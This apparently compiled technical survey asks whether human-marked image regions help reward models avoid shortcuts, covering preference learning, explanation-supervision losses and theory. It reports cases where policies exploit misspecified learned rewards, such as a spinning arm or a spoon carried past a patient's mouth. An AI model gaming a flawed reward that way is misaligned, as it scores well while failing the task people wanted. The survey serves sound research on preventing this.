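# Do human-marked image regions make reward models right for the right reasons?

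## Reward models, shortcuts and marks that say why

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores behaviour or outputs, such as a clip of a robot at work or a generated picture. Engineers train it on human judgements, then train or select a second system to score as highly as possible. This lets people teach a task that they can recognise when it is done well but cannot write down as a formula. A known weakness is that the reward model can learn to score something that merely accompanied the good examples, and training then pushes the second system towards that instead of the task.

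One proposed remedy is to have the person who picks the better clip also mark the part of the image that shows the reason for the choice. Training then pushes the model to base its score on that part. Any training that uses such marks in addition to labels or preferences is called explanation supervision. Most of the careful tests of it have been on image classifiers and systems that answer questions about pictures, with far fewer on reward models.

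### From comparisons to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method that the studies below follow. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair, usually within three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Write r(A) for the model's total score over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

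$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp r(A)}{\exp r(A) + \exp r(B)}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The model can work directly from the screen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, with game frames as input.

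The second system is the policy, which chooses the actions. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, adjusts the policy to raise its total predicted score. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy at the same time, with people comparing new clips as the policy changed. Other projects train the reward model only once, on a fixed set of comparisons.

### A verdict without its reason

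Suppose a robot arm has to push an object to a target. In every clip that people preferred, the background happened to be blue, and in every clip they rejected it was grey. Let q stand for how well the arm pushes and b for the background (1 for blue, 0 for grey), and let the model's score be

$$r = w_q\,q + w_b\,b$$

If the first weight is zero and the second is 5, the preferred clip scores 5 higher in every training pair. The model then gives the human choice a probability of 99.3%, even though the pushing has no effect on the score. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't change this. If the backgrounds are swapped, the same model gives the better clip a probability of 0.7%.

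The background here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label or preference in the training data but is not the reason for it. Many papers call this a spurious feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built this blue-and-grey test for reward models that take images as input in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a program to supply the preferences. After the swap, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model ranked only 23% of pairs correctly on the pushing task and 11% on a version with a wall in the way, compared with 50% for random guessing.

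They also ran a version with two cubes, in which the cube to pick up was the larger one and was always red in training. When the colours were swapped, a model given numerical descriptions of the scene fell from 98% to 54%, and one given images fell from 83% to 17%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the problem to the feedback itself, because a comparison carries "at most a single bit of information" and the model can fit it using any cue that matches.

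Theoretical work supports this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference data as an observational study and ask when such data can reveal causes. This requires, among other things, that every combination of the relevant factors can occur. If two factors always vary together, nobody can separate their effects, and if they nearly always do, separating them takes a great deal of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with unlimited data.

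Skalse and colleagues add that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example from imitation learning, where a robot copies demonstrations and has no reward model. If the cup always stands next to a bowl, the robot may learn to locate the cup by the bowl, and then fail to grasp the cup when the bowl is moved.

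Ordinary testing does not catch the problem either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in certain corners. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures made the same way but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A network that relied on shape, location or the number of white pixels would have passed the first test.

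With a reward model, the policy then amplifies the mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part q and a spurious part s, r = αq + (1 − α)s. A policy that starts from π₀ and trains against r, with λ setting how closely it must stay to its starting point, ends up as

$$\pi(z \mid x) \propto \pi_0(z \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha q + (1-\alpha)s}{\lambda}\right)$$

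where x is the prompt and z the output. Take a fairly good reward model with α = 0.8, and let λ = 0.1. Of two outputs with the same true quality and the same starting probability, the one with an extra unit of s becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

### High accuracy, bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) provided the first systematic evidence that this happens in reward learning, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, used that reward to label 52,326 pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. Each pair of figures in the table lists the policy trained on the learned reward first.

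| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Score under the learned reward | Score under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (touch a target) | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding (bring a spoon to a patient's mouth) | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The middle columns matter most because they show that the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the competent one in all three tasks. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the competent policy would still have scored higher.

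The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was very weakly correlated with high reward in the training runs, but a spinning arm reaches speeds far higher than any in those runs, so a small wrong weight on speed produced a large score. In Feeding, nearly every training run approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. It therefore rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

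Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Distractor features.** Removing inputs with no bearing on the true reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved the Reacher policy. It did not help in Feeding, because the misleading correlation there involved a feature that the task really needs.
- **Noise.** Errors in the simulated preferences wrecked policies while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.
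- **Partial observability.** When the Feeding reward model could not observe the food, the policy's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either.

The failure on Itch Scratching seems to come from a feature too complex for the model to learn, rather than from a shortcut in the strict sense. The task stayed unsolved after the team removed the distractors, cleaned the preferences and made everything observable. Performance improved sharply only when they added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch. On a simpler running task, Half Cheetah, larger datasets produced a learned reward that roughly matched the true one. The models took short lists of numbers as input rather than images, and the team computed the preferences from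 the true reward rather than collecting them from human raters.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark of six small grid tasks for studying this problem. "Offline" means that the comparisons come from a fixed set of recorded runs. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so still water predicts success, but a model that rewards still water will reward the agent for stopping anywhere. The other tasks include a shortcut based on position or colour, for example by making most of the keys yellow.

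Results varied widely between runs. On a task with lava to avoid, ordinary preference learning averaged a return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the spread to how often the reward model learned the wrong goal. Their own method, which chooses informative comparisons and sorts the recorded runs into a full ranking, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. In a separate count, it failed in 2 of 25 runs and the ordinary method failed in 6 of 25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The ordinary method became as consistent only with 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as the new method used. More data can therefore help when the recorded runs include some exceptions to the shortcut. The inputs were again numerical.

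Reward models for text can also reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (2026) reports that one model that writes out its reasoning did this at rates between 37% and 62% on three benchmarks. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound.

### Marking the place

A spatial explanation marks where in an image a person sees the reason for a judgement. It can be a box, a mask that follows an object's outline, a heatmap of importance, a few clicked points, or a trace of the person's gaze. In the pushing example, the rater might draw a box around the arm and the object and leave the blue background outside it.

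Some marks cover what should *not* matter. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used binary masks with a 1 wherever the input is irrelevant, and penalised the model's sensitivity to those parts of the input. Other training methods hide or alter the unmarked regions.

Some marks described as "human" are made by a program. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) used three sets of pictures and questions. For one, people uncovered a blurred image with the mouse, and the places they uncovered became a heatmap. For the other two, the marks came from the program that generated the scene or the question. Program-made marks are cleaner than those a hurried rater would draw, so a method that does well on them may not do as well on marks from raters.

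A mark also indicates only a location. It can separate the arm from the background, but not size from colour in the red-cube test, because the large cube and the red cube occupy the same pixels.

### What counts as the right reason

Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" only if its learned rules hold up on new data and agree with what experts in the field know. Researchers have measured this in four different ways.

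The most direct measure is accuracy on a shifted test set, where the shortcut is unrelated to the label or goes with the opposite one, as when Hwang and colleagues swapped the backgrounds.

A model relies on the cues that change its output. A reliance test changes or isolates one cue and measures the effect. For example, one could recolour the background of a single clip, leave the arm unchanged, and see whether the score changes. Ying and colleagues use three such tests. They check whether a model still answers correctly from the marked regions alone, whether its answer stays the same when unmarked regions change, and whether its confidence drops when only unmarked regions remain.

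Plausibility and faithfulness both describe an attribution map, which is a computed estimate of how much each part of the input affected the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility as agreement with human highlights. Ying and colleagues compute a rank correlation between the map and the human mark.

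A map's faithfulness has to be tested on the model. In one common method, erasure, researchers delete the regions that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's confidence falls, then keep only those regions and check whether it holds. Human marks should not be used in this test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a map is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the map. Erasure scores are only proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

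A map that matches the human mark perfectly is plausible but unfaithful if the score depends on the background. If the model does use the background, a map that highlights it is faithful, but the model relies on the wrong region. This distinction is especially important for explanation supervision because, when training rewards agreement between map and mark, good agreement afterwards shows that the training met its target, but someone still has to check whether the model's behaviour changed.

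Ying and colleagues found that the measurements often disagreed in question-answering models. Across models trained on one dataset, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. Their best method raised accuracy on the shifted test set from 36.8% to 43.8%, while its plausibility score fell from 28.8 to 22.7. Within single predictions, plausibility was associated with correctness only where the map was also faithful. The reliance tests predicted accuracy on shifted data poorly, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.33, compared with 0.86 for accuracy on ordinary test data. None of these studies ran the same comparison on reward models, but the definitions of the measurements don't depend on the kind of output.

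A reward model matters for the policy it produces, and a model that relies on a shortcut can still produce a good policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined models that score images, trained directly on the true reward and not on preferences. In a grid game that pays 1 when the agent covers a goal block, the model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible. A reliance test confirmed this: when the team deleted the block, the score went to nearly 1 with the agent nowhere near it. Yet a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new version of the game with two goals, because the agent still gained by covering a block. Michaud and colleagues point out that the learned reward would fail if the game included an object that removed every goal block, because it would send the agent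 straight to that object.

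## How human marks enter the training loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to lower a single number, the loss. Ordinarily the loss depends only on how well the outputs match the labels or preferences, so a mark has no effect until someone builds it into the loss or the inputs. Most methods add a term:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{mark}}(f, x, m)$$

Here x is the image, y the label and f the model. The mask m is 1 at pixels inside the human mark and 0 elsewhere. The added term has weight λ.

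### Penalising sensitivity outside the mark

The input gradient, ∇ₓf(x), gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. It is the simplest attribution map. Ross and colleagues penalise it wherever the mark is absent:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \Big\| (1-m)\odot \nabla_x \sum_k \log f_k(x) \Big\|^2$$

where fₖ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class k, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

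The pushing example shows the intended effect. The score was w_q q + w_b b, with the arm inside the mark and the background outside it. If the penalty applies directly to the score, its gradient with respect to the background is w_b, and the penalty is λw_b². The penalty is therefore 25λ for a model with a background weight of 5 and zero for a model that scores only the pushing, which can fit the training preferences just as well.

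Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradient inside the mark instead, but decided against it because a confident model should often have small gradients even in the relevant region, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. Images without a mark can stay in the training set with the penalty switched off.

Engineers usually choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant λ = 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value outweighed the label term so heavily that the model did no better than chance.

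Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, apply the idea to medical scans, with a doctor's outline of the lesion as the mark. Their basic version penalises the gradient of the output for "unhealthy" outside the lesion. A "contrast" version penalises the gradient of the difference between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \Big\| (1-m)\odot \nabla_x\, |f_1(x) - f_0(x)| \Big\|$$

They reason that a feature raising both outputs equally does not affect the diagnosis, so only features that separate the classes need a penalty. This penalty is the closest classifier equivalent to penalising the difference between two reward scores.

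### Matching the whole map to the mark

A penalty on attribution outside the marked region sets no target for attribution inside it. Alignment losses also push attribution up inside the region.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) does this for a system that answers questions about pictures. An object detector cuts the picture into regions. Each region gets a human importance score, s = E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average heatmap values inside and outside it. A region with averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The model's own importance for region i, aᵢ, is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that describe the region.

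Human scores run from 0 to 1 and gradients have no fixed range, so the loss compares only the order of the regions:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \sum_{(i,j)\,:\; s_i > s_j,\; a_i < a_j} (a_j - a_i)$$

If the person ranked a baseball bat above the crowd, but the model's importances are 0.2 for the bat and 0.5 for the crowd, that pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. Selvaraju and colleagues always use the gradient for the correct answer, because it is hard to say what evidence should support a wrong one.

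Ying and colleagues use cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions. With a for the attribution map, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mark}} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot m}{\|a\|\,\|m\|}$$

This also avoids the problem of scale, but training can lower the loss without making the score less sensitive to the background. If a model's score has a gradient of 5 both inside and outside the mark, the loss is 0.29. Raising the inside gradient to 45 while the outside gradient stays at 5 reduces the loss to 0.006. Any penalty on a map already rescaled to a fixed total has the same weakness, but the unscaled penalty of Ross and colleagues does not.

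Some networks also compute attention weights, which set how strongly each region feeds into later layers. Supervising these weights is simpler, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that the later layers need not use what they receive. In their tests, supervising attention did not reduce the model's reliance on language shortcuts, and Ying and colleagues dropped it after early experiments.

### Why gradient penalties are expensive

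Training lowers a loss using its derivative with respect to the parameters. When the loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, that derivative must itself be differentiated with respect to the parameters, giving ∇_θ∇ₓf. The standard procedure is double backpropagation, in which one pass computes the input gradient and another differentiates the resulting penalty with respect to the parameters.

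Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes training with a gradient penalty as ordinary training on a network of twice the depth. For a network with L layers, he counts 2L − 1 of the most time-consuming operations in a normal training step and 5L − 2 in a step with the penalty. With 50 layers, that is 99 operations versus 248. In some cases the count with the penalty drops to 4L − 1, or 199, such as when the penalty is on a plain linear output of a network built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A convolutional reward model often has this form.

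The penalty can work on ReLU networks even though they consist of linear pieces, within which the input gradient stays constant as the image changes. The gradient still depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it. It jumps at the edges between pieces, but Etmann shows that averaging over a batch of images smooths out much of this.

Memory is often the tighter limit. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, estimate that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed. When they ran the method of Ross and colleagues on skin-cancer images, they had to cut the batch size to 16 and could not search widely for good settings. These constraints may partly explain the method's poor results in their comparison.

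Their own method, CDEP, replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition. As the image passes through the network, the method splits the output into β, the contribution of a chosen region S, and a remainder. The loss is then the distance between β and a target, which is zero for a region the model should not use:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = |\beta(x_S) - 0|$$

This method needs only first derivatives. According to *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021), it adds a small, constant amount of memory, and engineers can freeze the early layers of a pretrained network. But each type of layer needs its own splitting rule, which may rule out some networks, including those based on attention, according to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019).

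Another way round the problem is to estimate the gradient's size by nudging the image. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, take a small step h in the direction d in which the loss ℓ rises fastest:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

With d held fixed, this method again needs only first derivatives, and it added about 50% to training time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Finlay and Oberman designed it to protect classifiers against tiny malicious edits. They used no marks, but restricting d to the unmarked pixels would turn their formula into a penalty outside the mark.

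### Hiding part of the image

Mask-based augmentation uses the mark to make new training images. Let c be some neutral filler. Two altered images follow from each original:

$$x_{\text{in}} = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot c \qquad\qquad x_{\text{out}} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot c$$

The image x_in keeps only the marked region, and x_out keeps everything else. Ying and colleagues define three losses on such images.

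**Sufficiency** trains the model to give the correct label from the marked region alone:

$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log f_y(x_{\text{in}})$$

**Uncertainty** trains it to spread its probability evenly over all K answers when the marked region is missing. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{1/K}{f_k(x_{\text{out}})}$$

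With two possible answers, a model that assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10% has a loss of 0.51, and one that assigns 50% to each has a loss of zero.

**Invariance** compares the model's output on the marked region alone with its output when a random selection u of the unmarked regions is visible too:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{in}})\,\|\,f(x_{\text{in}+u})\big)$$

"Invariance" can also refer to a penalty on attribution. Ying and colleagues tried a version that leaves the image unchanged and penalises the rescaled attribution map outside the mark. It worked better in their tuning, so their combined method, VisFIS, uses it alongside Sufficiency, Uncertainty and the cosine loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) also uses "Invariance" for an attribution penalty.

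All three augmentation losses need only first derivatives, but they require running the model on extra images. Choosing the filler is difficult because a careless choice creates new cues. Dembinsky and colleagues use the average background colour, and they cover a removed object with a circle because a shoe-shaped hole would still reveal a shoe. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) reshuffles the unmarked pixels each time. This destroys any shapes there but keeps the overall brightness and colours, so the model can still use a colour as a shortcut.

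### Comparing the model's internal activations

Viviano and colleagues also propose ActDiff, which compares the two images inside the network instead of at the output. Let o(x) be the list of values that one layer computes for image x. The loss is the distance between the values for the full image and those for the version with a shuffled background:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \| o(x_{\text{in}}) - o(x) \|$$

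The training loss includes the distance between a layer's outputs for an image with its background intact and for the same image with its background scrambled. The layer is near the end of an 18-layer network. If the distance is zero, every later layer receives the same values for both images, so the model's final output can't depend on the difference. The model still trains on full images, which is what people will use it on.

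In an adversarial variant, a second network learns to tell from these internal values whether the background was shuffled, and the main network learns to prevent this. As a control, Viviano and colleagues train on the shuffled images without the extra loss and test on normal ones, to see whether that loss achieves anything that shuffling the background alone would not.

### Giving the mark to the model

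A mark can also be part of the input, as it is for robot policies in *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024). A person clicks on the relevant parts of a few frames, and software turns each click into a blurred spot on a heatmap. A separate network learns from these examples to predict a heatmap, m̂, for any frame, so nobody has to mark the rest.

For a convolutional network, the simplest option is to add the heatmap as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. The model becomes f(x, m̂), and the loss needs no extra term. Liang and colleagues also tried multiplying the image by the heatmap, which darkens the regions the predictor marks as irrelevant.

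For a transformer, they use the heatmap as a prediction target. An encoder receives a fraction of the patches from an image and its heatmap, and training rewards it for information that lets a decoder fill in the missing patches of both:

$$L = d(\hat{x}, x) + d(\hat{m}', \hat{m})$$

where d measures the reconstruction error, and x̂ and m̂′ are the reconstructed image and heatmap. Liang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output.

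None of this penalises using the background. The encoder even has to retain background information to reconstruct the image. The heatmap makes the relevant region easier to find, but whether the policy relies on that region depends on the rest of training. A reward model with a heatmap channel would also need the heatmap predictor to work on any new images the policy produces.

### The same losses for a preference pair

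The methods above were designed for classifiers, question-answering and captioning systems, and policies. Adapting them to a reward model takes only algebra, but their results on those systems don't show how well the adapted versions work.

Let r be the reward model, x_A the preferred clip, x_B the rejected one, and Δ = r(x_A) − r(x_B). The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) is the probability that the model gives to the human choice. Adding a gradient penalty on each score gives

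$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda\Big(\|(1-m_A)\odot\nabla r(x_A)\|^2 + \|(1-m_B)\odot\nabla r(x_B)\|^2\Big)$$

Penalising the gradient of the score difference Δ instead is equivalent here, because clip A affects only the first score and clip B only the second. The gradient of Δ is therefore ∇r(x_A) for the pixels of A and −∇r(x_B) for those of B, and squaring removes the minus sign.

It matters whether the penalty applies to scores or to probabilities. For the shortcut model with a background weight of 5, the table gives the penalty, before multiplying by λ, for one pair where the model's predicted preference is nearly certain and one where it is evenly split.

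| Gradient penalised | Model 99.3% certain | Model at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Each score, or the score difference | 50 | 50 |
| Log-probability of the human choice | 0.002 | 12.5 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities, as in Ross and colleagues | 48.7 | 0 |

The gradient of log σ(Δ) contains the factor 1 − σ(Δ), which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. A penalty on this gradient would nearly vanish once the model had used the shortcut to fit the training pairs. The gradient of the sum of both log-probabilities contains the factor 1 − 2σ(Δ), which is zero when the model is undecided. Penalising the gradient of the scores avoids both problems.

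The same change in both clips can shift their scores without changing the score difference Δ. For example, if both backgrounds turn from grey to blue, each score rises by 5. The model's comparisons are unaffected, but a policy that can choose its background will still learn to choose blue. The individual scores must therefore be insensitive to any irrelevant cue the policy can influence. If the policy can't influence the cue, as with a prompt that both outputs share, the equal rise in both scores is harmless.

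The augmentation losses translate as follows, with Δ_in and Δ_out for the score differences on the two kinds of altered clip:

$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{in}})$$

$$L_{\text{unc}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[4\,\sigma(\Delta_{\text{out}})\,(1-\sigma(\Delta_{\text{out}}))\big]$$

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \big(r(x_{\text{in}}) - r(x_{\text{in}+u})\big)^2 \quad\text{for each clip}$$

Sufficiency trains the model to prefer the same clip when both backgrounds are hidden. A model that scores only the background can then do no better than 50%, so it has to learn something about the pushing. But it can still use the background when it is visible. Suppose the better clip leads by one unit on both pushing and background, and the model gives each a weight of 5. With the backgrounds hidden, the model prefers the better clip with 99.3% probability, but when the backgrounds are visible and swapped,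 the two cues cancel and the probability drops to 50%.

The uncertainty loss targets the background weight directly. With only the backgrounds visible, this model assigns a 99.3% probability to the blue clip being preferred, which gives a loss of 1.81. The loss reaches zero only when the two scores are equal. The gradient penalty limits each score separately, but this loss constrains only the difference between them, so the two scores could still rise and fall together.

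Invariance closes that gap by penalizing changes in each clip's score separately. The penalty is the squared difference in scores, which replaces the KL divergence because a reward is a single number, not a set of probabilities. Changing the background from grey to blue moves the score by 5 and so adds 25 to the loss. Comparing preference probabilities would give a weaker penalty, since a fall in Δ from 7 to 5 only lowers the probability from 99.9% to 99.3%.

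A rater may also mark a clip to show what is *wrong* with it. A penalty applied outside the mark still works, because it ignores whether the marked region raises or lowers the score. A ranking loss like that of Selvaraju and colleagues uses signed gradients, so it would need the sign reversed for such marks.

### Changing the map or changing the evidence

Dembinsky and colleagues divide losses that use human marks into those that constrain the attribution map and those that use the mark to alter the training data. With an attribution penalty, the model still receives the whole image, including the shortcut, and training changes a map computed from the model. The model's behaviour changes only as far as that map accurately reflects which parts of the image the model uses.

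A gradient can be unfaithful because it describes only tiny changes. Suppose the score depends on the background through a steep step, r = 5σ(20(b − ½)), where b is 0 for grey and 1 for blue. The curve is nearly flat at both colours, with a gradient of about 0.005, so the penalty is close to zero. Yet changing grey to blue raises the score by 5. Finlay and Oberman similarly warn that in ReLU networks, a small gradient does not guarantee that the loss stays small nearby.

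Mask-based augmentation changes the image the model trains on. When the background is hidden, the model can't use it to fit the label, whatever an attribution map shows. This works only if the mark separates the shortcut from the real reason. A coloured tint over the whole image, for example, remains visible inside the mark, so the model can still use it.

The boundary between attribution penalties and methods that alter the image depends on how the map is computed. Ying and colleagues also tested leave-one-out maps, which hide one region at a time and record how much the output changes. Pushing such a map to zero outside the mark has the form of an attribution penalty, but it measures the model's response to a real change in the image, much as Invariance does. ActDiff also runs the model on altered images, but it compares internal values instead of outputs. In the planted-shortcut tests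 of Dembinsky and colleagues, the attribution penalties mainly improved the maps, while Sufficiency did more to change what the models relied on.

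## What theory says a mark can and cannot guarantee

When a shortcut and the real reason fit the preferences equally well, a penalty outside the human-marked region can make the reward model favor the real reason, or the shortcut if the mark is in the wrong place. Both outcomes are possible even when the reward has only two features.

### A reward with two features

Take the pushing example again, with x₁ for how well the arm pushes and x₂ for the colour of the background:

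$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

In every training pair, the preferred clip leads by one unit on both features. The score difference is w₁ + w₂, so the preferences constrain only the sum of the weights, and weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well. Ridge regularisation, also called weight decay, breaks the tie with a small penalty on the squared weights. If a rater marks the arm and the object, the gradient penalty outside the mark falls on w₂, and the loss is

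$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(w_1+w_2)}\big) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,w_2^2$$

where β sets the strength of the weight decay and λ that of the gradient penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the trained weights:

$$\beta w_1 = (\beta+\lambda)\,w_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,w_1+w_2}}$$

With no gradient penalty, the two weights must be equal, and for β = 0.1 both are 1.06. If the background then reverses, the better clip still leads by one unit on pushing but trails by one on background. The score difference becomes w₁ − w₂ = 0, so the model is equally likely to choose either clip.

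A penalty of λ = 10 makes the background weight 1/101 of the pushing weight, and the model chooses correctly after the reversal. If the rater marks the background by mistake, the same penalty applies to the pushing weight instead, and the model gets every choice wrong.

| Feature penalised | w₁ (pushing) | w₂ | Probability given to the better clip in training | The same after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
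| Neither | 1.06 | 1.06 | 89% | 50% |
| Background | 1.62 | 0.02 | 84% | 83% |
| Pushing | 0.02 | 1.62 | 84% | 17% |

The right mark and the wrong mark lead to the same training loss and the same perfect ranking of new pairs of the same kind, so a bad mark can't be detected from the preferences alone. Detecting it requires a shifted test set or a reliance test.

The penalty can also have no effect. In the red-cube test, size and colour both lie inside the mark, so neither weight is penalised and the model still does no better than a coin flip. If there is another shortcut outside the mark, penalising it makes the model rely more on the shortcut inside. With three features that all lead by one unit, each weight is 0.81 without the penalty. The penalty cuts the weight on the outside shortcut almost to zero but raises the other two to about 1.06. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance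 via Robust Feature Attribution*, acknowledge that a model that loses some of its shortcuts may rely more on the rest.

In the two-feature case, any penalty on the background is enough to give the right choice, because the two cues start out tied. Real backgrounds fill many pixels. If D background pixels each lead by one unit, the score difference after the reversal is

$$w_1\left(1 - \frac{D\beta}{\beta+\lambda}\right)$$

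which is positive only when λ is greater than (D − 1)β. With 1,000 background pixels and β = 0.1, λ has to exceed 99.9. A weaker penalty reduces the reliance on the background but still leaves every reversed pair wrong.

Neural networks also learn which features to compute, and the linear example leaves this out. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes linear models as useful for understanding shortcuts, but cites recent work in which feature learning matters for designing robust training methods.

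### What a constraint is worth in labels

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out how much a correct explanation can save in labelled data. In their set-up, people state a constraint on some unlabelled examples, such as "the gradient on the background should be near zero". Training then considers only models whose average violation is at most τ, and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on n labelled examples. Leaving out a correction for the limited number of annotated examples, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

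$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \mathrm{err}(h^*_\tau) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_\tau) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here h is the trained model, 𝓗_τ is the set of models that satisfy the constraint, and h*_τ is the best model in that set. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit n random labels. The more easily a set can fit random labels, the more data it needs before training accuracy is a reliable guide to accuracy on new data.

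The constraint helps by shrinking 𝓗_τ, which lowers R_n. But if it excludes all the good models, as it does when the mark is on the wrong feature, err(h*_τ) rises.

Marks can greatly reduce the number of labels needed for a given guarantee. Pukdee and colleagues quote a standard bound on the complexity of a linear model, which grows with the typical size of the inputs and shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. If marks rule out the same 90% of pixels in every image, and all pixels vary equally, the bound falls to √0.1, or about 32%, of its former value, so a tenth of the labels would give the same guarantee.

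Their theorem for linear models assumes that the explanation gives the direction of the whole weight vector to within an angle τ, which is far more information than a rater's box contains. With 1,000 input features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), their bound falls to about a tenth of its original value, so reaching the same bound would take about a hundredth as many labels.

For networks with one hidden layer, the constraint requires the model's gradient to lie within τ of a reference gradient. With m hidden units and a total output weight of at most B, the result improves on the standard bound only if τ is below 2B/(3m), which is 0.067 for B = 10 and m = 100. The proof also requires the constraint to hold at almost every possible input, not just the annotated ones.

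These results also assume that the labelled, annotated and test examples all come from one distribution, and that the shortcut works within it. The theorem therefore explains why marks might reduce the number of labels needed, but not why they would help once the background's link to the label reverses. Pukdee and colleagues show that the benefit of marks shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. In the two-feature example, by contrast, adding training pairs never fixes the model, but a correct mark does.

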